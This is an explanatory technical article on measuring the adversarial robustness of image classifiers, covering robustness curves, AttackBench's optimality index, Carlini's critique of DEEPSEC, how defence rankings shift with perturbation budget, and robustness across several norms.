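Averaging only over successful attacks gives defence B a smaller mean distance than defence A's 7.8, even though the excluded images are the ones on which B was hard to break. The median is safer as long as failures count as large distances and make up less than half the images. A robustness curve would reveal the two failures because it would level off at 20% instead of reaching zero.

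The mean distances for the elastic-net attack on Mądry's MNIST defence cover only the digits on which the attack succeeded. It succeeded on about 40% of the digits at its lowest confidence setting and nearly all of them at its highest, so the means at different settings are also taken over different sets of digits.

Leaving out images that the model already misclassifies causes the opposite error. These images have a distance of zero, so excluding them raises the mean to 9.75 for defence A and 10.8 for defence B. Excluding them can also make a defence's mean rise when its accuracy on clean images falls. If defence A also misclassified the clean image that now has a distance of 5, its mean over all ten images would fall from 7.8 to 7.3, but its mean over correctly classified images would rise from 9.75 to 10.4.

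Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified. In some, any change in the predicted label counts as a successful attack. Under that rule, a misclassified image has a distance above zero, and the smallest successful perturbation may correct the model's answer.

Averaging the distances from a fixed-budget attack is also misleading, because such an attack does not search for the smallest perturbation that works. PGD at 8/255 usually changes at least one pixel value by nearly the full budget, so its average L-infinity distance would be near 8 levels for both defences.

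### One model, or a new model at every budget

Papers on adversarial training often contain a plot that looks like one model's robustness curve but combines results from several models. For example, de Jorge and colleagues trained a separate network for each perturbation budget and tested it at that budget. A single network has the same clean accuracy whatever budget it is tested at, but in their ImageNet results for FGSM training with a random start, clean accuracy was 56.29% for the network trained at 2/255, 50.81% for 4/255 and 47.67% for 6/255.

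A sudden drop in accuracy means something different in each kind of plot. For plain FGSM training on ImageNet, accuracy under PGD dropped almost to zero between 4/255 and 6/255 because the network trained for 6/255 had collapsed through catastrophic overfitting. The network trained for 4/255 might have done much better at 6/255. On a curve for one network, the same drop would mean that perturbations between 4/255 and 6/255 could break nearly all the images still classified correctly at 4/255. A plot of separately trained networks can also rise with the budget, if training fails at one budget and works at a larger one, but the true curve of a single network cannot.

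Researchers can also fix the test budget and vary only the training budget, as de Jorge and colleagues did on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 8/255. When they raised the training budget from 8/255 to 12/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 46.08% to zero for models trained using FGSM with a random start. GradAlign, which penalises changes in gradient direction, gained at best about 2.5 points from a larger training budget, reaching 50.6%, while its clean accuracy dropped from 81.9% to 73.29%.

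A plot of separately trained networks helps someone who knows the budget in advance choose a training method. Someone who must deploy one network against attackers of unknown strength needs that network's curve across test budgets. An axis labelled only "ε" could appear on either plot, so the caption should give both the training budget and the test budget.

### AttackBench's optimality index

Evaluators can also use robustness curves to compare attacks on the same model, where a lower curve means a stronger attack. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench for this purpose because papers introducing new attacks had used different models, measures and amounts of computation. They allow each attack 2,000 queries per image. After that, their software returns a correct prediction and a zero gradient, so the attack can make no further progress. The software also saves the smallest successful perturbation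 each attack finds, since some implementations return only the last one.

They then take, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in the pool has found. The curve drawn from these distances is the best available estimate of the model's true curve. The optimality index measures how close a single attack comes to it:

index = (a·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (a·ε₀ − area under the best curve)

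Here a is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, and both areas stop at ε₀. An attack that never finds an adversarial example has an area of a·ε₀ under its curve and scores 0. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 1. The subtraction is necessary because the raw area depends on clean accuracy, which differs between models.

Suppose the distances for defence A are the smallest found by any attack in a pool, and they give an area of 7.8. Clean accuracy is 0.8 and ε₀ is 12, so an attack that never succeeds has an area of 9.6. A weaker attack that needs one extra level on each of the eight correctly classified images has an area of 8.4 up to ε₀. Its index is (9.6 − 8.4) / (9.6 − 7.8), or 0.67.

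The same shortfall of one level on defence B gives an index of 0.90. Cinà and colleagues intended the index to penalise attacks less on models that are harder to break, but ε₀ depends entirely on the most robust image in the test set. If one of defence A's distances of 12 were 24, the index for the same one-level shortfall would rise from 0.67 to 0.93. Small differences in the index between models are therefore hard to interpret, although the index ranks attacks on a single model in the same order as their areas.

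A score near 1 means that no attack in the pool did much better, but it doesn't prove that the distances are the smallest possible. All the attacks in AttackBench use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could cause the whole pool to overestimate the smallest distances.

### What AttackBench found

Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and 35 of those on four ImageNet models. The table compares the highest-ranked attack on CIFAR-10 with a one-step gradient attack, which for L-infinity is FGSM. The index is an average over the five models.

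| Norm | Highest-ranked attack | Its index | One-step index | One-step success with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | 28.0% | 97.7% |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | 37.9% | 97.6% |
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | 62.9% | 97.6% |

PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. With no limit on perturbation size, the one-step attacks fooled the models on almost every image, so their success rates look nearly as good as those of the best attacks. Their low indices reflect the much larger perturbations they needed. The search over budgets had already let FGSM use a different step length for each image, so a badly chosen ε cannot explain its low score. FGSM used far less computation, at about 60 of the 2,000 queries.

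APGD was designed for a fixed budget, but with the budget search it ranked alongside the best minimum-norm attacks. Both kinds of attack can therefore work well for drawing a curve, though the search can be slow. On ImageNet under L1, APGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD scored 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long. No attack scored 100% on average, so different attacks found the smallest perturbation on different images, which is another reason to combine them.

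The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. The original L1 version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in the widely available Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. The toolbox defaults to five random starts instead of one, which used up the queries before the search could try smaller budgets. This is a poor default under a query limit rather than a mistake in the attack, and the gap might shrink if both versions had unlimited queries.

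On ImageNet under L-infinity, the original APGD code scored 39.1%, while a version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss. They also found programming errors that made some attacks crash, including one triggered by a particular class label.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise these results and urge practitioners to check an attack's implementation before relying on it. Their paper uses the same experiments, so it does not independently confirm the rankings.

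Scionis and colleagues used the index to build sets of minimum-norm attacks and compare them with AutoAttack. With 12,000 queries, their set matched or beat AutoAttack's index on all 13 test models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. They drew straight lines between AutoAttack's results at ten budgets, which may have put AutoAttack at a disadvantage because a straight line lies above any part of a curve that flattens out as it falls. At the standard L-infinity budget, where the comparison needs no interpolation, their set matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models, and robust accuracy was an average of 0.2 points lower under AutoAttack.

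## Ranking defences tested at different budgets and norms

Two robustness scores are comparable only if they come from essentially the same test. If one paper reports 60% robust accuracy for its defence and another reports 50%, a difference in budget, attack or test images could easily explain the gap.

### What has to match

| Condition | Effect of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Norm | The attacks search different sets of perturbations |
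| Budget | A larger budget can only lower true robust accuracy |
| Pixel scale | The same number can stand for a budget several times larger or smaller |
| Test inputs | One set may be easier, or one paper may leave out images the model already gets wrong |
| Attack strength | The weaker attack gives the defence a higher score |
| Attacker's knowledge | Images built on a different model usually fool the defence less often than images built on the defence itself |

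Matching ε is also not enough if the two attacks use different formulas, because one may apply a much smaller perturbation than the other.

Two defences can sometimes be ranked even if they were tested at different budgets. Suppose defence A keeps 60% accuracy at 8/255 and defence B keeps 50% at 4/255, under the same norm and on the same images. A defence cannot do better at a larger budget than at a smaller one, so A is ahead at both budgets if its 60% is accurate. A weak attack on B would not change the ranking, since a stronger one would only lower B's score. The attack on A does have to be strong, because a better one might push A below 50%. If A had scored its 60% at 4/255 and B its 50% at 8/255, we could not tell from the scores which defence was better.

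Small test sets add sampling error. With 1,000 images and a robust accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points. Testing both defences on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. If defence A withstands the attack on 55 images that defence B gets wrong, and B withstands it on 45 that A gets wrong, A leads by one point with a standard error of about one point, so the lead could be due to chance.

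### How the training budget favours a defence

Adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbations within the training budget but does not directly train a network to resist larger ones. In a simplified example, suppose a network can recognise images by fine texture or by overall shape. Texture gives the right label for 95% of images, but an attack that changes pixels by 3 levels can erase it. Shape gives the right label for only 80%, but survives changes of up to 10 levels. Training with a budget of 2 levels favours texture, because no attack within that budget can erase it, while training with a budget of 8 levels favours shape. The network that relies on texture would then rank higher in a test at 2 levels but could rank lower in a test at 8.

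| Test budget in levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a budget of 2 | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with a budget of 8 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

The second network is far more accurate than the first at 8/255, but 15 points less accurate at 2/255 and on clean inputs. Real networks combine many cues, so their accuracy falls gradually as the test budget grows, but they also tend to lose clean accuracy when trained with larger budgets.

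Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

In the GradAlign experiments by de Jorge and colleagues, a larger training budget lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points and raised robust accuracy by about 2.5 points. The larger budget therefore improves overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about 77% of the inputs.

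A researcher comparing two training methods can train both with the same budget, or try several training budgets for each method and compare each method's best result at the test budget. The second approach is fairer when the methods work best with different training budgets, provided the researcher picks those budgets using images outside the final test set.

### The DEEPSEC comparison

One large comparison failed to meet most of these conditions. In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) presented a platform that tests many attacks and defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, called the results fundamentally flawed and misleading.

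The most serious problem was that the attacks never used a defended model's gradients. Under the platform's instructions, a user trains undefended models, attacks them and saves the altered images, then trains the defended models and tests them on the saved images. Carlini compares this to testing one cipher with the exact pattern that breaks a different cipher. The results show how well attacks transfer from undefended models, but the DEEPSEC paper described them as a white-box test.

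The saved images were also weaker than they should have been. On the undefended MNIST model, DEEPSEC reported that FGSM with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 30.4% of inputs, while Carlini's version reached 66%. The table shows FGSM and three other attacks. JSMA changes a small number of pixels, and γ limits the share it can change. BIM is the basic iterative method.

| Attack | Success in DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere |
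|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% with Carlini's version |
| JSMA, γ = 0.1 | 76% | 95% with the CleverHans version |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% in earlier work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% in earlier work |

In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini gives 61% for FGSM instead of 66% and explains how he got it. He copied the weights of DEEPSEC's model into another software framework, confirmed that the two copies agreed on every training and test image, and ran FGSM from the CleverHans library. He then gave the altered images to the original model, which misclassified the same 61%. He doesn't explain the five-point difference in either version, but both figures are at least twice what DEEPSEC reported.

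In the draft, a run of DEEPSEC's own code gave 38.3%, which Carlini treated as a significant departure from the published 30.4%. The finished version weakens that criticism by reporting 16 runs of the code, which had an average success rate of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Both 30.4% and 38.3% are within one standard deviation of that average, while 61% is more than four above it. The variation is strange because FGSM has no random step, and drawing a new sample of 1,000 images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. DEEPSEC reported no error bars, and Carlini points out that variation this large would make many of its comparisons between attacks statistically insignificant.

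DEEPSEC also put PGD adversarial training at a disadvantage. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network only on attacked images, for 83 passes through the training data. DEEPSEC trained a smaller network on a mixture of clean and attacked images for 20 passes. It ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above PGD training, which contradicts earlier results. Carlini suggests that the differences in training may explain this contradiction.

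DEEPSEC's rankings also depended on each defence's average accuracy over all the attacks, although a real attacker would choose the one that works best. About 50% of the weight in this average fell on L-infinity attacks, 45% on L2 attacks and 5% on L0 attacks. These weights come only from how many attacks of each kind the platform included, but they can change which defence ranks higher. Suppose one defence scores 80% under L-infinity attacks and 20% under the other two kinds, while another scores 45% under all three. The first averages 50% with DEEPSEC's weights and ranks ahead, but it averages 40% and ranks behind if the three norms are weighted equally.

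Some of the budgets were too large for a useful test. On CIFAR-10, DEEPSEC used L-infinity budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual 8/255. PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was designed for changes below 0.031, so a failure at 0.2 does not contradict any claim about it. Other tests allowed changes of 0.5 or 0.6. At 0.6, an attacker can move any pixel to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, and so can replace the image with a low-contrast version of a different one.

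On MNIST, an attacker with a budget of 0.6 did worse than one with a budget of 0.2, which should have alerted readers to a problem. In the draft, Carlini attributes an anomaly in the same table to the use of FGSM, a single-step method.

DEEPSEC also compared attacks using different sets of images, because it tested the defences only on images that had already fooled the undefended model. A one-step attack towards the least likely class had fooled that model on 134 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its multi-step version had fooled it on all 1,000. Against PGD training, the multi-step attack then succeeded on 163 images and the one-step attack on about 52. As success rates, these were 16.3% of 1,000 and 39% of 134, so the weaker attack looked more than twice as effective.

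The DEEPSEC paper concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. According to Carlini, most of them had 0% robustness against the best attacks known at the time. He recommends disregarding DEEPSEC's main results except as evidence about transfer. His recommendation seems right, because correcting the FGSM code alone would not have made the test white-box.

Ling and colleagues later wrote on the project's front page that they had "re-constructed" all the code to make it easier to read and adapt. The page does not mention the critique and still describes testing defended models on saved images. The *DEEPSEC* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, dates the last code change to 21 May 2019, the month the critique appeared, and lists 15 open issues.

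### How far rankings move with the budget

The ranking of defences can depend on the budget, even when every defence faces the same attacks on the same images. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models on 1,000 images per dataset and ranked them with AutoAttack at ten budgets for each norm. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five ranks over the range of budgets. Under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two ranks.

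These counts may exaggerate the instability, because many models have almost the same score. At the L2 reference budget of 0.5, ten of the 19 gaps between neighbouring CIFAR-10 models are below one percentage point, and the models in 9th to 13th place all score between 64.2% and 65.8%. On ImageNet, the top three models at 4/255 score 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, so only nine images in 1,000 separate first place from third.

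Near-ties cannot explain all the moves, however. At the L2 reference budget, the smallest gap between CIFAR-10 models five places apart is 3.1 points, between 8th and 13th. Gaps may be much smaller at other budgets, particularly large ones where most models score close to zero. Because the published tables give scores only at the reference budgets, it is unclear how many of the 17 moves are between near-ties.

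A rough check compares the CIFAR-10 ranking at an L2 budget of 0.5 with the ranking by area under the whole robustness curve, using the same 12,000-query set of attacks for both. Of the 190 pairs of models, 28 change order between the two rankings. Only three of those pairs were within one point of each other at 0.5, so most of the reversals are not near-ties at that budget. However, 19 of the 28 involve C8 or C9. C8, trained against L1 attacks, rises from 14th place to 3rd, and C9, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, rises from 15th to 7th. No other model moves more than four places.

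C9 and C19 are the clearest example of a ranking that changes with the budget. C19, which was trained against L-infinity attacks, leads by 71.1% to 58.9% at an L2 budget of 0.5, but C9 overtakes it at larger budgets. The 12-point gap is too large to be sampling error. C19 is still the better choice for defending against L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, though C9 might be preferable if much larger ones are the concern.

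Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of models whose L-infinity curves cross beyond the reference budget. At 4/255 on ImageNet, I3 leads I1 by 53.9% to 45.2%, but I1 moves ahead at larger budgets. They don't explain why there is only one such pair. A likely reason is that all ten ImageNet models and 12 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models were trained to resist L-infinity attacks, probably at similar budgets, so their curves fall at similar rates. The L2 comparison mixes models trained for several norms.

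### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index to avoid choosing a reference budget. For each test image, they find the smallest successful perturbation against every model in the pool and keep the largest of these distances:

d*(x) = max over models f of d(x, f)

The curve drawn from these distances is the defence frontier. It represents an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model in the pool. The index for a real model is

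index = area under the model's curve / area under the frontier

Both areas are measured up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Every model's curve has also reached zero by then, so each area equals a mean distance. The index therefore ranks models in the same order as their mean smallest distance, and dividing by the frontier's area puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

Three invented models and three images show how the index depends on the pool. Distances are in brightness levels.

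| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean | Index, pool of P and Q | Index, pool of P, Q and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6.0 | 90% | 45% |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3 | 80% | 40% |
| R | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10.0 | – | 75% |

Adding R halves the index for P and Q, although neither model changes. Their order stays the same because the index divides both by the same frontier area. Index values from different pools are therefore not comparable, which is why Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference pool.

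R comes first even though it misclassifies two of the three clean images, because its one large distance is enough to give it the highest mean. If the areas stopped at 12 levels, R's mean would fall to 4 and it would come last. The index has no reference budget, but like any area under a robustness curve, it depends on where the range ends.

The index also depends on the attacks. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm, the ranking was the same with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. But in the L0 ranking on CIFAR-10, C15 led C8 by half a point with 4,000 queries and trailed it by 6.6 points with 12,000. All the attacks use gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could get an index that is too high.

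There may also be more than one L-infinity crossing beyond the reference budget. C6 scores 1.3 points below C4 at 8/255, but its index is higher (87.7% against 83.8%). C4 keeps 67.8% accuracy at 8/255, so the area under its curve is at least 0.678 × 8, or 5.4 levels. The frontier's area is then at least 6.5 levels, and C6's lead of 3.9 index points is worth at least 0.25 levels. To gain all of this below 8/255, C6 would have to average at least 3 points above C4 over that range and still fall behind by the time the budget reached 8/255. That is possible, but it seems more likely that C6 overtakes C4 beyond 8/255.

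### The case for a fixed budget

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy at one budget per norm. The exact budget may be arbitrary, but the leaderboard fixes its threat model in advance, so researchers cannot pick the budget that suits a new defence. A defence trained for 8/255 is also tested at that budget, whereas DEEPSEC tested PGD training at 0.1 and 0.2, which it was not designed for.

A fixed budget also makes it possible to measure progress over the years. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy in 2017. The top model in the RobustBench paper kept 66.58%, and the model that Bartoldson and colleagues described in 2024 kept 73.71%. The 2017 figure comes from PGD and the later ones from AutoAttack, so the true improvement is probably larger than the difference between these figures. An index relative to a pool could show this progress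 only if someone recalculated it for every old model whenever the pool changed. The model with 73.71% is not in the pool of 30, so C6 ranks first under L-infinity only among 20 selected CIFAR-10 models.

The fixed budget also gives researchers who want a high rank a reason to train near 8/255, regardless of how their defences perform at other budgets. C4 and C19 both score 67.8% under AutoAttack at that budget, so a user cannot choose between them from that score alone.

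A fixed-budget score works well for tracking progress on an agreed problem, but a user who does not know the attacker's limit needs the curve of accuracy against budget. A leaderboard could provide both by ranking models at the reference budget and publishing the size of the smallest perturbation known to fool each model on each image, so that readers could draw the curve.

### Robustness to several norms at once

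RobustBench ranks defences separately for L2 and L-infinity, and a defence that ranks high under one norm may not rank high under another. The table gives AutoAttack scores from Scionis and colleagues for five CIFAR-10 models at the reference budgets.

| Model | Trained against | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| C10 | L-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
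| C11 | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| C8 | L1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| C9 | all three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

C6 has the highest L-infinity index of the 20 models but ranks 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. C15 and C16, the two models trained against L0 attacks, rank fourth and first by the L0 index, but both have 0% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

Comparing scores across a row is less reliable than comparing them down a column, because the L2 and L-infinity budgets are not equally difficult. C10 scores higher under L2 than under L-infinity, but a smaller L2 budget would raise its L2 score without any change to the model. The higher score therefore does not show that C10 is more robust to L2 attacks in general.

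C10 and C11 are the most useful pair to compare because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same research group. C11, which was trained under L2, is 13.5 points worse than C10 under L-infinity, but 11.4 points better under L2 and 37.8 points better under L1. An L-infinity leaderboard would rank C10 higher, although C11 is far more robust to sparse changes.

Models trained against the same norm can also differ widely under other norms. All ten ImageNet models were trained against L-infinity attacks, and I1 and I2 score almost the same at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, with 45.2% and 46.0%. At an L1 budget of 40, I1 scores 8.6% and I2 36.0%. At an L2 budget of 3.0, they score 6.5% and 27.5%. A user who chose between them on the L-infinity score alone would miss a difference of more than 20 points under each of the other norms.

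If an attacker can choose the norm, the relevant measure is robust accuracy against the union of the budgets, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed L1, L2 and L-infinity perturbation. This accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of the three separate scores, so it is at most 43.1% for C11 and 9.1% for C6. It may be much lower, because different norms can break different images. If an L1 attack breaks 40 of 100 images and an L-infinity attack breaks a different 40, each separate score is 60%, but the score against the union is 20%. An evaluator therefore has to combine the results image by image instead of averaging the scores, which would repeat DEEPSEC's mistake.

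To train for several norms, a researcher can attack each training image once per norm and combine the losses. Tramèr and Boneh considered two ways to do this. One trains on the largest of the losses and the other on their average:

min over θ of E [ max over norms p of (max over δ in S_p of L(θ, x + δ, y)) ]

min over θ of E [ average over norms p of (max over δ in S_p of L(θ, x + δ, y)) ]

S_p is the set of perturbations allowed under norm p. If the three attacks on an image produce losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0, the first method trains only on the largest loss, 2.0. The second trains on the average, 1.1, so part of the training goes toward attacks the model already resists. The first method corresponds directly to the union measure. Both methods need an attack for each norm, so training against three norms takes roughly three times as much computation as training against one, if the attacks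 use equal numbers of steps.

C9 appears to show the loss of accuracy that Tramèr and Boneh found when they trained models for several norms. C8, trained only against L1 attacks, matches C9 under L-infinity and beats it under L1 and L2. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the L2-trained C11 has the highest score under its worst norm. These results are weak evidence against training for several norms, since the table contains only one model trained that way and the models may also differ in architecture and training data.

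The choice of budgets also affects what such training can achieve. An L1 budget of 0.5 lies inside an L2 budget of 0.5, so a defence trained only for L2 could be reported as robust to both norms. The usual L1 budget of 12 adds perturbations, including large changes to a dozen values, that neither of the other two budgets allows.
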